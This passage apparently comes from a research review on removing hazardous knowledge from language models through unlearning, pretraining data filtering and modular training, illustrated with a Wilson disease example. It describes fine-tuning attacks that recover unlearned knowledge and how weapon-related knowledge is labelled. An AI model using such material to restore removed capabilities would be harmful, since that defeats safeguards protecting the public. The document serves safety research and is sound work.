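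The low success rate in both groups is better evidence for a third component than the lack of difference between them. Everyone could look up written instructions online, yet about 94% failed to complete the core tasks. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video can show techniques that are hard to describe. Comparing the groups measures only what a model adds to internet access, so it is weak evidence of how much the work depends on written specifics in general.

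A lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. In one task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which are failures of written knowledge. Over half of the people without language models succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill. The trial is consistent with a third component, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from that component rather than from bad advice or too little time.

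The trial also used models from mid-2025, with two newer ones added only in its last weeks. Later models probably make fewer written mistakes, so the result is a poor guide to how much current ones could help a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent study that compared people with and without access to a model, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Experts judged written plans, and the study confirmed a material improvement from model access in one of the four domains. Nobody carried out laboratory work, so the study can't show whether better plans lead to greater practical success.

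### Which skills have two parts

A skill divides most cleanly into general ability and specifics when a model can do the whole task itself and mistakes reveal little about what it lacks. One example is diagnosing Wilson disease from a patient's notes. A doctor who wrongly suspects hepatitis may not find out for months, and even then the patient's decline doesn't reveal that copper is the cause. Removing the few relevant facts should make a model fail at this diagnosis unless it can get them another way.

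Writing in a niche programming language also takes both general skill and specifics, but a model missing the specifics may recover some of them from a compiler's clear error messages. Capture-the-flag challenges are similar, because an agent soon learns whether an attempt has worked. Other security work can give slower or less informative feedback, so fifteen practice challenges with one model are weak evidence that the whole field works this way. The division into general skill and specifics hardly fits persuasion, which needs no particular fact.

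Laboratory work seems to have three parts, and unlearning can remove only what the model knows. In the toy model, this would mean multiplying the success rate by the chance that a person can carry out the physical steps. If that chance were 10%, supplying all five missing specifics would raise success to about 7% instead of 67%. The specifics would still be necessary, but their effect would be hard to detect in a test on novices. The same written help could make a much larger difference to a trained laboratory worker, who already has the hands-on skill. But such a worker is also more likely to know the specifics already, and a trial of novices can't show whether the skill or the prior knowledge matters more.

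## How can the enabling specifics be identified?

Any textbook of liver medicine sets out the facts that a doctor needs for Wilson disease and for little else. Nobody publishes such a list for a dangerous skill, so a developer has to make one. The developer chooses a threat model, splits the task into stages, asks experts which items, if missing, would block progress, and discards the items that harmless work also needs. The developer then finds and labels the text that teaches the remaining items.

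### From a threat model to a list

A threat model describes who might misuse the language model, what they want and what they already know. It affects which specifics should be removed, because different people get stuck at different points. To keep a model from helping a student diagnose Wilson disease, it may be enough to remove the fact that the disease exists. A liver specialist already knows that, so the model could help her only with finer details, such as how to read a borderline test result, and those would be the items to remove.

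Li and colleagues wrote threat models for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry before writing any questions for WMDP. They divided a cyberattack into four stages: gathering information about the target, finding a flaw and building a tool that exploits it, using the tool, and keeping control of the system afterwards. They concentrated on the second stage because it is often the hardest. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a valuable target can take years, but once somebody has packaged the exploit, far less skilled attackers can use it.

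A stage can still draw on thousands of facts, and specialists are needed to identify the ones that matter. In the medical example, a developer might ask liver specialists where their trainees go wrong and learn that the trainees read the notes well and order sensible tests but never think of copper. For WMDP, academics and technical consultants wrote questions that an attacker might encounter while developing an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole dataset cost over $200,000. But an attacker will also encounter many easy questions, so this method is more reliable for finding relevant items than for finding the ones that block progress. A supply test on each item would give better evidence, but it would be slow and, for dangerous items, possibly risky.

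The next step is to exclude from removal the knowledge that harmless work needs. Li and colleagues wrote questions mainly about attack and left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures. Where a weapon has several components, they chose the ones with mainly offensive uses. Some of these decisions were value judgements. For example, they included an area of virology that gene therapy relies on because they believed the public gains little from wide access to it, though a patient reading about her own treatment might disagree. They also wrote chemistry questions but didn't try to make the model unlearn chemistry, since they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to its general ability.

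Ceruloplasmin would be a hard case at this step because it also matters in other disorders. The toy model suggests that a developer can often leave such an item off the list, as long as the list still includes at least one item that the task requires and the model can't easily work out. A longer list mainly protects against mistakes about which items meet both conditions.

### Why the list is itself hazardous

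Most of the items on a list of enabling specifics are probably public already, scattered among textbooks, papers and websites. An attacker's difficulty is knowing which ones matter. The more accurately the list separated the few items whose absence blocks progress from everything else in the field, the more it would help an attacker. Anyone who obtained it would have the written help that a supply test provides.

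Li and colleagues therefore wrote WMDP's questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the most sensitive information. A precursor comes earlier on the same path, so a model that loses it should also lose much of what builds on it. A neighbour comes from a topic in which some questions are far more dangerous than others, and lies near the edge of the sensitive part. A component is one of several parts that a weapon needs. For Wilson disease, a precursor might be how a healthy liver disposes of copper, a neighbour might be Menkes disease, in which the body has too little copper, and a component might be the ceruloplasmin test.

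Li and colleagues then had experts flag any questions that seemed sensitive, and removed those at once. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields. Lawyers also checked that publishing the dataset would comply with US export controls.

This protects the specifics but makes the target less precise. How a healthy liver disposes of copper is ordinary physiology, and a model that lost this knowledge would be worse at much more than diagnosing one disease. A developer could keep an exact list for internal use and publish only the substitutes, but then outside researchers couldn't check whether the list was right. The tools made from the list need protection too, because a classifier built to find hazardous text for removal could also help an attacker find it in public documents.

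### A legal test for "required" technology

Export-control law draws a similar line. A government that restricts sales of an advanced product also wants to restrict the know-how behind it, but most of that know-how is ordinary engineering. For many products, the US Export Administration Regulations restrict only the technology "required" for the controlled item, defined as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

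This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "required". Under the regulations' definitions, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a common type of memory chip is advanced if it has 128 layers or more. Suppose a control on know-how used the same threshold. A manufacturer couldn't make a 128-layer chip without knowing how to make a 100-layer one, but only the extra techniques needed to reach 128 layers would count as required. Similarly, a doctor can't diagnose Wilson disease without knowing what the liver does, but the facts about copper distinguish this diagnosis from others.

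With this test, experts can ask what someone with all the ordinary knowledge of the field would still lack, which is a better question than "is this relevant to an attack?" But the test has two limits as a guide to unlearning. It depends on a measurable threshold, such as a number of layers, and "able to help with an attack" has no obvious equivalent. Technology can also be "required" in the legal sense even when harmless products use it, so a developer would still have to discard dual-use items separately.

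### Analysis, demonstration and exploit

Recent work in cybersecurity offers a candidate for the missing threshold. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 430 tasks, built from known vulnerabilities, into three phases. In the analysis phase, a model explains the flaw. In the demonstration phase, it produces what security researchers call a proof of concept, a minimal input or procedure that shows the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash. In the exploit phase, the model uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as access to private data.

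Saebo and colleagues treat analysis as safe and exploits as risky, but demonstrations can be either. Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would leave an attacker less work. A demonstration rated 1 only triggers the flaw, while one rated 4 already achieves an attacker's goal or needs only trivial changes to do so. Saebo and colleagues set their main cutoff between 2 and 3, which classed 157 demonstrations as safer and 273 as riskier.

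The experts often disagreed, even though they had detailed instructions and more than five years of experience on average. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether to allow or refuse 82.4% of the time. Experts would probably agree less often if they had to name the blocking items in a loosely described attack.

Saebo and colleagues found some experimental support for the line by asking two models to build exploits with and without a working demonstration. On the 27 tasks with a demonstration rated 4, supplying it raised the number of successes from 15 to 26 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 21 to 26 for MiMo V2.6 Pro. On the 24 tasks with a demonstration rated 3, successes rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18, respectively. They report that the benefit of a demonstration jumped between ratings 2 and 3, although they had only 25 tasks with the two lower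 ratings.

The models also completed 46% to 78% of the higher-rated tasks without the demonstration. As with the agent in the capture-the-flag runs, it isn't clear whether they remembered the specifics they needed or worked them out.

The division into phases is a crude but usable rule for refusing requests. Saebo and colleagues score a policy by adding the share of safe requests it accepts to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracting 1. A policy that accepts every analysis request and refuses everything else would score 0.733, while the best of the ten models they tested scored 0.724. However, this policy refuses all 157 of the safer demonstrations.

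It is less useful as a boundary for unlearning, which has to separate kinds of knowledge rather than kinds of request. Explaining a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding why the program misbehaves. The best candidates for removal would be items needed only in the exploit phase, such as techniques for turning a limited effect on a program into full control of it. Saebo and colleagues didn't try to isolate these items, and defenders who test their own systems by attacking them would still need some of them.

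### Labelling whole documents

Once developers have a list, they need to find the text that teaches the items on it. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from papers they had used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept the passages most relevant to their topics. This works for a modest forget set, but a whole pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read through.

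In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six automatic ways to label text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wanted the labels for data filtering, but a developer could also use them to choose a forget set. The table shows how each kind of labeller might recognise a document about Wilson disease.

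| Labeller | How it works |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from examples of documents with and without material on the disease |
| Prompted classifier | A large language model reads the document together with written rules about what to flag |
| Holdout loss | A model with extra exposure to articles on the disease predicts the document's words much better than an ordinary model does |
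| Word-pair model | Words and adjacent pairs, such as "low ceruloplasmin", raise or lower a score |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely names from a list, such as the disease and its drugs, occur in the text |

Chen and colleagues built two versions of the holdout-loss labeller. One fine-tunes a model on harmful documents, and the other puts such documents in the model's prompt. Of all the methods, name matching takes the least compute, and the word-pair model takes orders of magnitude less than even the small language model. The prompted classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole corpus.

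Chen and colleagues compared the labellers by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the labeller flags). A perfect labeller scores 1. The prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned classifier 0.94. Name matching had no score because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

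These scores come from a test on synthetic documents, which Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write because they had no labelled ones. The harmless documents were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The test measured how well a labeller could separate two sets of tidy answers, while real pretraining text includes forum posts, patents, news stories and badly scanned books.

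Harmful documents are also rare in real text, so even a good labeller can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a labeller catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. If half the documents are harmful, 94% of those it flags are harmful. If only one in a thousand is harmful, it flags about 64 harmless documents for every harmful one. The error rate on ordinary web pages should be much lower than 6%, since few of them resemble a chemistry answer. Chen and colleagues also inspected samples of what the filter flagged and found that the samples matched the material they wanted to remove, which they couldn't have learned from the F1 score alone.

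Training models on filtered text revealed the problem with the artificial test. The fine-tuned classifier scanned the corpus, and the prompted classifier was added as a second step. The resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions, although the filter was meant to make it do worse and the prompted classifier's F1 score had suggested that adding it would help.

Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Real documents may differ too much from the artificial ones for the test scores to carry over. The boundary of harmful content may also be too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. A simpler explanation is possible if the second step confirmed or rejected the first classifier's flags, because any harmful document it wrongly cleared would have gone back into the training text. The experiment didn't separate these explanations,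 but it does show that a labeller needs testing on the kind of text it will label.

Adding name matching didn't consistently help either, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing the names. This is somewhat discouraging for a narrow target, because a list of names is closer to a list of specifics than the other methods are. A document can mention Wilson disease in passing without explaining how to diagnose it, and another can describe a patient's copper levels without naming the disease.

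### Labelling single words

Filtering whole documents is imprecise when the knowledge to be removed is narrow. A textbook chapter on liver disease might devote one paragraph out of a hundred to Wilson disease, and a document filter could remove that paragraph only by removing the whole chapter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) labeled individual tokens instead. They tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

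The obstacle is the lack of a large collection of text with every token labelled. Rathi and Radford produced one using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject. Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B and had Claude write a short description of what activated each feature. Claude then sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had about 600 medical ones.

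A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the average. Requiring two features reduced the errors from those that also respond to related subjects such as biochemistry. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, until no more qualified. In the phrase "insert the catheter", this could label all three words as medical even if only "catheter" passed the first test. Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results.

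Running a model with nine billion parameters over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so they used these labels to train a classifier that needs less. They sampled 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 documents. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computing may depend on words that come later. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model. Those scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

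For a hazardous field, an autoencoder might not have enough suitable features. Rathi and Radford tried a fallback in which Claude labelled whole sentences or documents and every token inherited the label. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens. In another test, a larger token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels became more accurate than the weaker one, but a document classifier didn't improve similarly. These results suggest that the initial token labels don't have to be perfect, although even a small increase in the final error rate made filtering noticeably less effective.

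Medicine is a whole field, so this doesn't yet show that the method can find a handful of specifics. But one of the autoencoder's features responded to research on a single drug, which suggests that some features are narrow enough. Others might cover a specific only as part of a much broader topic.

The labels also describe a passage's topic, which may differ from what a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier would miss any text that improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. This is a bigger concern for procedures than for facts, because Ruis and colleagues found evidence that models learn procedures from many loosely related documents. Rathi and Radford suggest directly estimating each passage's influence on the dangerous ability, but they didn't test this.

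### Errors in the targets

Mistakes can enter before anyone labels any text. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, checked a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. One is about which command changes a file's permissions, which anyone who administers a computer might need to know. If these judgements are right, the share of harmless questions is somewhere between about 10% and 23%, given the sample size.

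These questions change what counts as a perfect score. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would guess on 108 of the questions, getting 25% right, and answer the other 20 as well as before. Easley and Farquhar's model started with 58% accuracy on the whole test, so they calculate the ideal score as

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

If the model had known the answers to all 20 harmless questions, which were mostly basic, the ideal score would be 37%. In that case, a score of 25%, which researchers usually treat as complete success on this test, would mean that the model had also forgotten some ordinary computing. Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while the same formula gives an ideal of about 28% for that model. Its final score was slightly below the ideal, as one would expect if too much had been removed.

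An average score can also hide dangerous knowledge that remains. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, built UNCD-Cyber, a test of roughly 34,000 questions about cyberattacks. They linked each question to concepts from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then applied cognitive diagnosis to each unlearned model. Teachers use this technique to infer which concepts a student has mastered when one question may test several.

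One unlearning method lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 61.96% to 16.81%, but the diagnosis indicated that the model still had some proficiency in "collection", the stage at which an attacker gathers data from a compromised system. Another method lowered accuracy to 50.10% and left "reconnaissance" largely unaffected. The 16.81% score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was not simply guessing, and its answers may not reliably reflect what it still knew.

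Average mastery across the concepts correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy (0.93). The diagnosis therefore adds little as a measure of overall forgetting, but it is more useful for finding what to remove next. Lang and colleagues identified concepts that had survived unlearning in several models, generated new forget data about them and unlearned again. This reduced the models' mastery of those concepts but slightly weakened their other abilities.

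A model can keep a concept and still lose the dangerous skill, because it may have lost something else that the skill needs. The developer needs to know whether every dangerous task has lost at least one item it can't do without, and neither an average score nor a list of surviving concepts can establish that on its own. The concepts in UNCD-Cyber are also much broader than enabling specifics. "Reconnaissance", for example, covers a whole stage of an attack. A test fine enough for a narrow target would need questions about each specific, and the developer would have to keep it as secret as the list of specifics.

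## How can the specifics be removed while general ability stays?

Once developers label the text that teaches the specifics, they can use it to change a finished model or to control what a new model learns. Changing a finished model costs far less, so most unlearning researchers have tried that first.

### Early methods and shared representations

Gradient difference is one of the simplest unlearning methods. Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Gradient difference raises that loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set by minimising

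L = −ℓ(forget) + α · ℓ(retain),

where ℓ is the prediction loss. The first term has no lower limit, so training can go on making the model worse at the forgotten text until it writes nonsense.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP in 2024, works on the model's activations instead. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a layer computes for each token. RMU minimises

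L = ‖h_new(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_new(retain) − h_old(retain)‖²,

averaged over tokens. Here h_new is an activation in the model being changed, h_old is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. The first term pushes activations for the forget text towards a meaningless vector, and the second keeps activations for the retain text where they were. RMU is the method that lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score close to guessing with little loss on MMLU.

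Neither objective specifies which part of the forget text the model should forget. An article on Wilson disease also contains English grammar, ordinary physiology and the reasoning that doctors use for every liver disease. A little linear algebra shows why the update affects all of these. Suppose a layer multiplies each incoming activation h by a weight matrix W. One training step on the forget text changes W by

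ΔW = η Σ g_t h_tᵀ,

where h_t is the activation for token t, g_t is the direction in which the objective pushes the layer's output, and η is the step size. For any other token, with activation h′, the output then shifts by

ΔW h′ = η Σ g_t (h_t · h′).

The dot product h_t · h′ measures how much the two activations overlap. The update therefore changes the output for every token whose activation overlaps with those in the forget text, even if the token is unrelated to Wilson disease.

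In an invented example with two dimensions, the first measures a token's relevance to medicine in general, and the second its relevance to copper disorders. A token from an article on Wilson disease has the activation (4, 1), and one from an article on hepatitis has (4, 0). Their dot product is 16, while the Wilson token's dot product with itself is 17, so an update meant for Wilson disease would change the output for hepatitis 94% as much. A retain set with articles on hepatitis would reduce this side effect, but only for the subjects it covers.

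### The retraining test

A model that scores low after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may only have become harder to reach. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger devised a test to distinguish these two cases. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on some of them and tested it on the others. They chose independent facts, so that knowing some wouldn't help in guessing the rest. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 100 unrelated people. If fine-tuning on 80 of the birthdays also brings back the other 20, those 20 must still have been in the weights.

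This retraining restored 88% of the models' original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. The unlearning methods tested included gradient difference and RMU. The result is particularly bad for narrow removal from open-weight models, because someone who already knows a few of the specifics could retrain the model on them to recover the others.

Deeb and Roger also tested a dataset of random birthdays, which they later corrected. In the revised paper, they apply the 88% figure only to facts learned in pretraining. They also suggest that unlearning may look more robust than it is when the facts to forget were taught through extra fine-tuning. The facts about invented authors in *TOFU* are taught this way, but a model learns most dangerous knowledge in pretraining.

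Running the same kind of unlearning for longer doesn't necessarily make it robust. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes a case where the probability of the harmful answer kept falling as unlearning continued, but the unlearning was not robust.

### Removing the common directions first

CIR is meant to fix both the damage and the easy recovery by changing what goes into the update. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. In the notation above, CIR works as follows.

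1. It records the activation h that enters a layer for each token, and the gradient g at the layer's output.
2. It applies principal component analysis to the activations and, separately, to the gradients. The leading directions are the ones that many tokens share.
3. It removes the part of each vector that lies along those directions. For an activation, this gives h̃ = h − Σ (h · v_i) v_i, where v_1, v_2 and so on are the leading directions.
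4. It computes the update from what remains, so that ΔW = η Σ g̃_t h̃_tᵀ.

In the two-dimensional example, the common direction is medicine in general. Removing it changes the Wilson activation from (4, 1) to (0, 1), whose dot product with the hepatitis activation is zero, so the update no longer affects hepatitis. Its effect on the Wilson token also falls, from 17 to 1, so the method needs larger steps or more of them to forget the same amount. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and won't separate this neatly. The method also doesn't remove anything about Wilson disease that lies along a common direction.

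The example suggests why ordinary unlearning is so easy to undo. Nearly all of the original update's effect came through the general medical direction. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on any medical text will restore that direction, and knowledge of Wilson disease may return with it. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi) similarly argues that existing methods change representations that the retain set uses and that a fine-tuning attacker also recovers, which makes unlearning both disruptive and reversible. Its method removes the leading principal components of the weight gradients before each update.

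*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR lowered accuracy, as measured after a relearning attack, much more than Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text. The NeurIPS abstract reports a drop 30 times as large for WMDP biology facts and 6 times as large for cybersecurity facts, with less than three seconds of GPU time per fact. Other versions of the abstract give different multiples, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. A ratio is also hard to interpret when the weaker method achieves very little. If Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy by half a point after the attack, a drop 30 times as large would be only 15 points.

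Of the methods that edit a finished model, CIR comes closest to the narrow proposal. But it protects only the directions that are most common across the text as a whole, so it could miss a rarer one that matters for some harmless task. For instance, it might not protect a feature used only by doctors who treat Menkes disease.

### Protecting harmless neighbours

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) protects the harmless tasks most at risk from unlearning. It collects harmless questions closely matched to hazardous ones, finds the directions the model uses for the harmless questions, and prevents any change along them. For Wilson disease, the protected questions might concern Menkes disease or ordinary uses of the ceruloplasmin test.

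*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* used 2,076 harmless questions for this purpose. For each layer it edited, the method averaged the matrix h hᵀ over all their tokens and found that matrix's leading directions. It kept enough of these, in most of the main tests, to account for 95% of the harmless activity. If the columns of V are those directions, the projection

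P = I − V Vᵀ

removes everything that lies along them. The method then replaces any proposed update ΔW with ΔW P. For an activation h′ made up entirely of protected directions, P h′ = 0, so the layer's output cannot change.

This guarantee applies only to the protected directions, and protecting more of them leaves fewer available for unlearning. In one analysis of four models with three or four billion parameters, 10 harmless questions took up 4.0% of a layer's dimensions on average, and 500 took up 26.6%. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% increased the share for 500 questions to 59%.

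The paper tested the method on 519 new pairs of harmless and hazardous questions. The best version used a small set of added weights to raise the model's loss on hazardous text, with the projection applied. On Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with hazardous questions fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still complied with every harmless one.

However, the harmless test measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct. A model that had forgotten how Menkes disease works could pass by answering confidently and wrongly. Qwen's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions also barely fell, from 49.3% to 48.0%, so it had kept most of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing. In line with this, the method had almost no effect on SmolLM3-3B, which hardly ever refused hazardous questions to begin with.

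One model did lose a lot on the hazardous questions. With the 95% threshold, Granite-4.2-3B fell from 38.4% to 28.1% on WMDP cybersecurity, but also from 52.4% to 32.3% on MMLU. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, it lost about 77% of its WMDP score and 73% of its MMLU score. The removal was therefore far from narrow, even though the model still complied with 99.8% of the harmless questions.

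The evidence that OBU also resists relearning is weak. OBU appeared to do so over 100 fine-tuning steps, but unlearning had lowered Qwen's score by only about 23 questions out of 1,987, which left little to recover. The comparison also didn't include any established method, such as RMU.

### Hiding single words during training

Methods used during training avoid having to extract knowledge that the model has already mixed with everything else. Data filtering usually leaves out whole documents. Rathi and Radford's token filter uses labels from a trained classifier and can hide a few words in a document while leaving the rest.

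Researchers have tried two ways of filtering individual words during training. Suppose an article says that patients with Wilson disease usually have low ceruloplasmin, and the filter labels "ceruloplasmin". With loss masking, the model still reads the word as context for later words, but training never rewards it for predicting the word. With removal, a placeholder replaces the word, so the model never sees it. Removal makes the surrounding text less coherent, while loss masking may let the model learn something about the labelled word from its use as context.

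Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering the training data. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute, the slowdown is tenfold. In the largest model, removing individual tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. The slowdown grew with model size.

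The factor of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. Rathi and Radford estimated it from a line fitted to the unfiltered models' results. The models covered about two orders of magnitude in compute, while a factor of 7,000 is nearly four, which suggests that they had to extend the line well below the smallest unfiltered model.

The filtered models also showed little medical knowledge on other tests. They scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on science and other subjects outside biology didn't noticeably change. Biology scores fell slightly. According to an AI judge, token filtering made the models' open-ended answers to consumer health questions at least ten times less correct; one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

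The knowledge was also harder to restore. At 1.8 billion parameters, bringing the medical loss back to normal took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after RMU, and about three times as much after loss masking. The models had never learned most of the medicine, so an attacker had to teach it to them rather than reactivate it.

Rathi and Radford found that a model without medical knowledge can still be taught to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, models trained with token removal declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The same models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so training a model to refuse only some topics within a removed field may not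 work.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering takes the knowledge away from every user, including doctors and security professionals who need it. Selective gradient masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead confines the knowledge to weights that the developer can later set to zero. Each text's label determines which weights the model can use and change when it trains on that text.

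| Label on the text | Weights that help predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to remove | All | Removable weights only |
| Knowledge to keep | General weights only | General weights only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Training on text about the chosen subject can use the model's general ability but cannot change it. The model trains on text in the second row without using the removable weights, which prepares it for their removal.

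In the main experiment, the developer trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The removable part of each layer consisted of one of its 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. The developer then set these weights to zero. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the resulting model predicted biology worse than models trained on filtered text. This was true even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%.

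Concentrating dangerous knowledge in removable weights can work better than filtering the training data, because labels are imperfect. A Wikipedia article on a famous chemist may contain some biology that a filter misses. Once the labelled examples have concentrated biology in the removable weights, unlabelled biology tends to update the same weights, an effect called absorption. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a 64-million-parameter model's training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the general weights.

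Absorption could be very useful for enabling specifics, since they often appear in text that is mostly about something else. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

The removal held up fairly well under fine-tuning. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering, while after RMU it took 13 million. An attacker with that much text can still reteach the model biology.

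### One removable module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The output of that part of the layer is

h_out = core(h) + Σ m_i · module_i(h),

where m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. With four subjects, a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

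GRAM uses the label on each piece of training text to decide which parts of the model learn from it. For text on a chosen subject, the core and that subject's module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the largest-scale tests. For general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes turned on too, so that the core works whether modules are on or off. At the 0.5 setting, the core's weights are frozen for only about half of the dual-use text, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during such text.

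The probability controls a trade-off that every method in this area faces. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in a small test on children's stories, the model got better at general stories and at the topics it was supposed to keep, because the core could learn from everything, but it also got better at the topics it was supposed to lose.

They measured performance with a compute ratio. For each subject, they recorded how an ordinary model's loss fell during training and fitted a curve to it. The ratio is

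CR = (training steps at which the ordinary model reached the tested model's loss) / (steps at which it reached its own final loss).

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and a model with its virology module off predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary one did at step 6,000. Its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the model should keep and low for those it should lose. Even a model that never saw a subject has a ratio well above zero, because general text teaches most of the language used to write about it.

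The results on children's stories show this. MaxEnt, in the last row, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set.

| Method | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering closely, and fine-tuning undid almost all of MaxEnt's effect. In one story, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, the model wrote that he found a small glowing alien. The story was still coherent with the module off, but he found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

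A more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The training data had 16 billion tokens of general text from web pages, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens on each subject, or 0.25% of the total. GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, using a fifth of their combined training compute. With only the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98, and turning on the other modules didn't lower it.

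To test whether the removed knowledge could be recovered, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from each subject, repeating the text up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. The test represents an attacker with little data. Roland and colleagues expect that more data or compute would partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model.

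They also tested the case where half the text has no label. In models with 400 million parameters, filtering left a compute ratio of 0.85 on removed subjects, because the models still learned those subjects from the unlabelled text. GRAM reached 0.60, with slightly lower general performance (0.96 against 0.99). This supports the earlier evidence of absorption. It matters because developers are unlikely to find every document that teaches an enabling specific.

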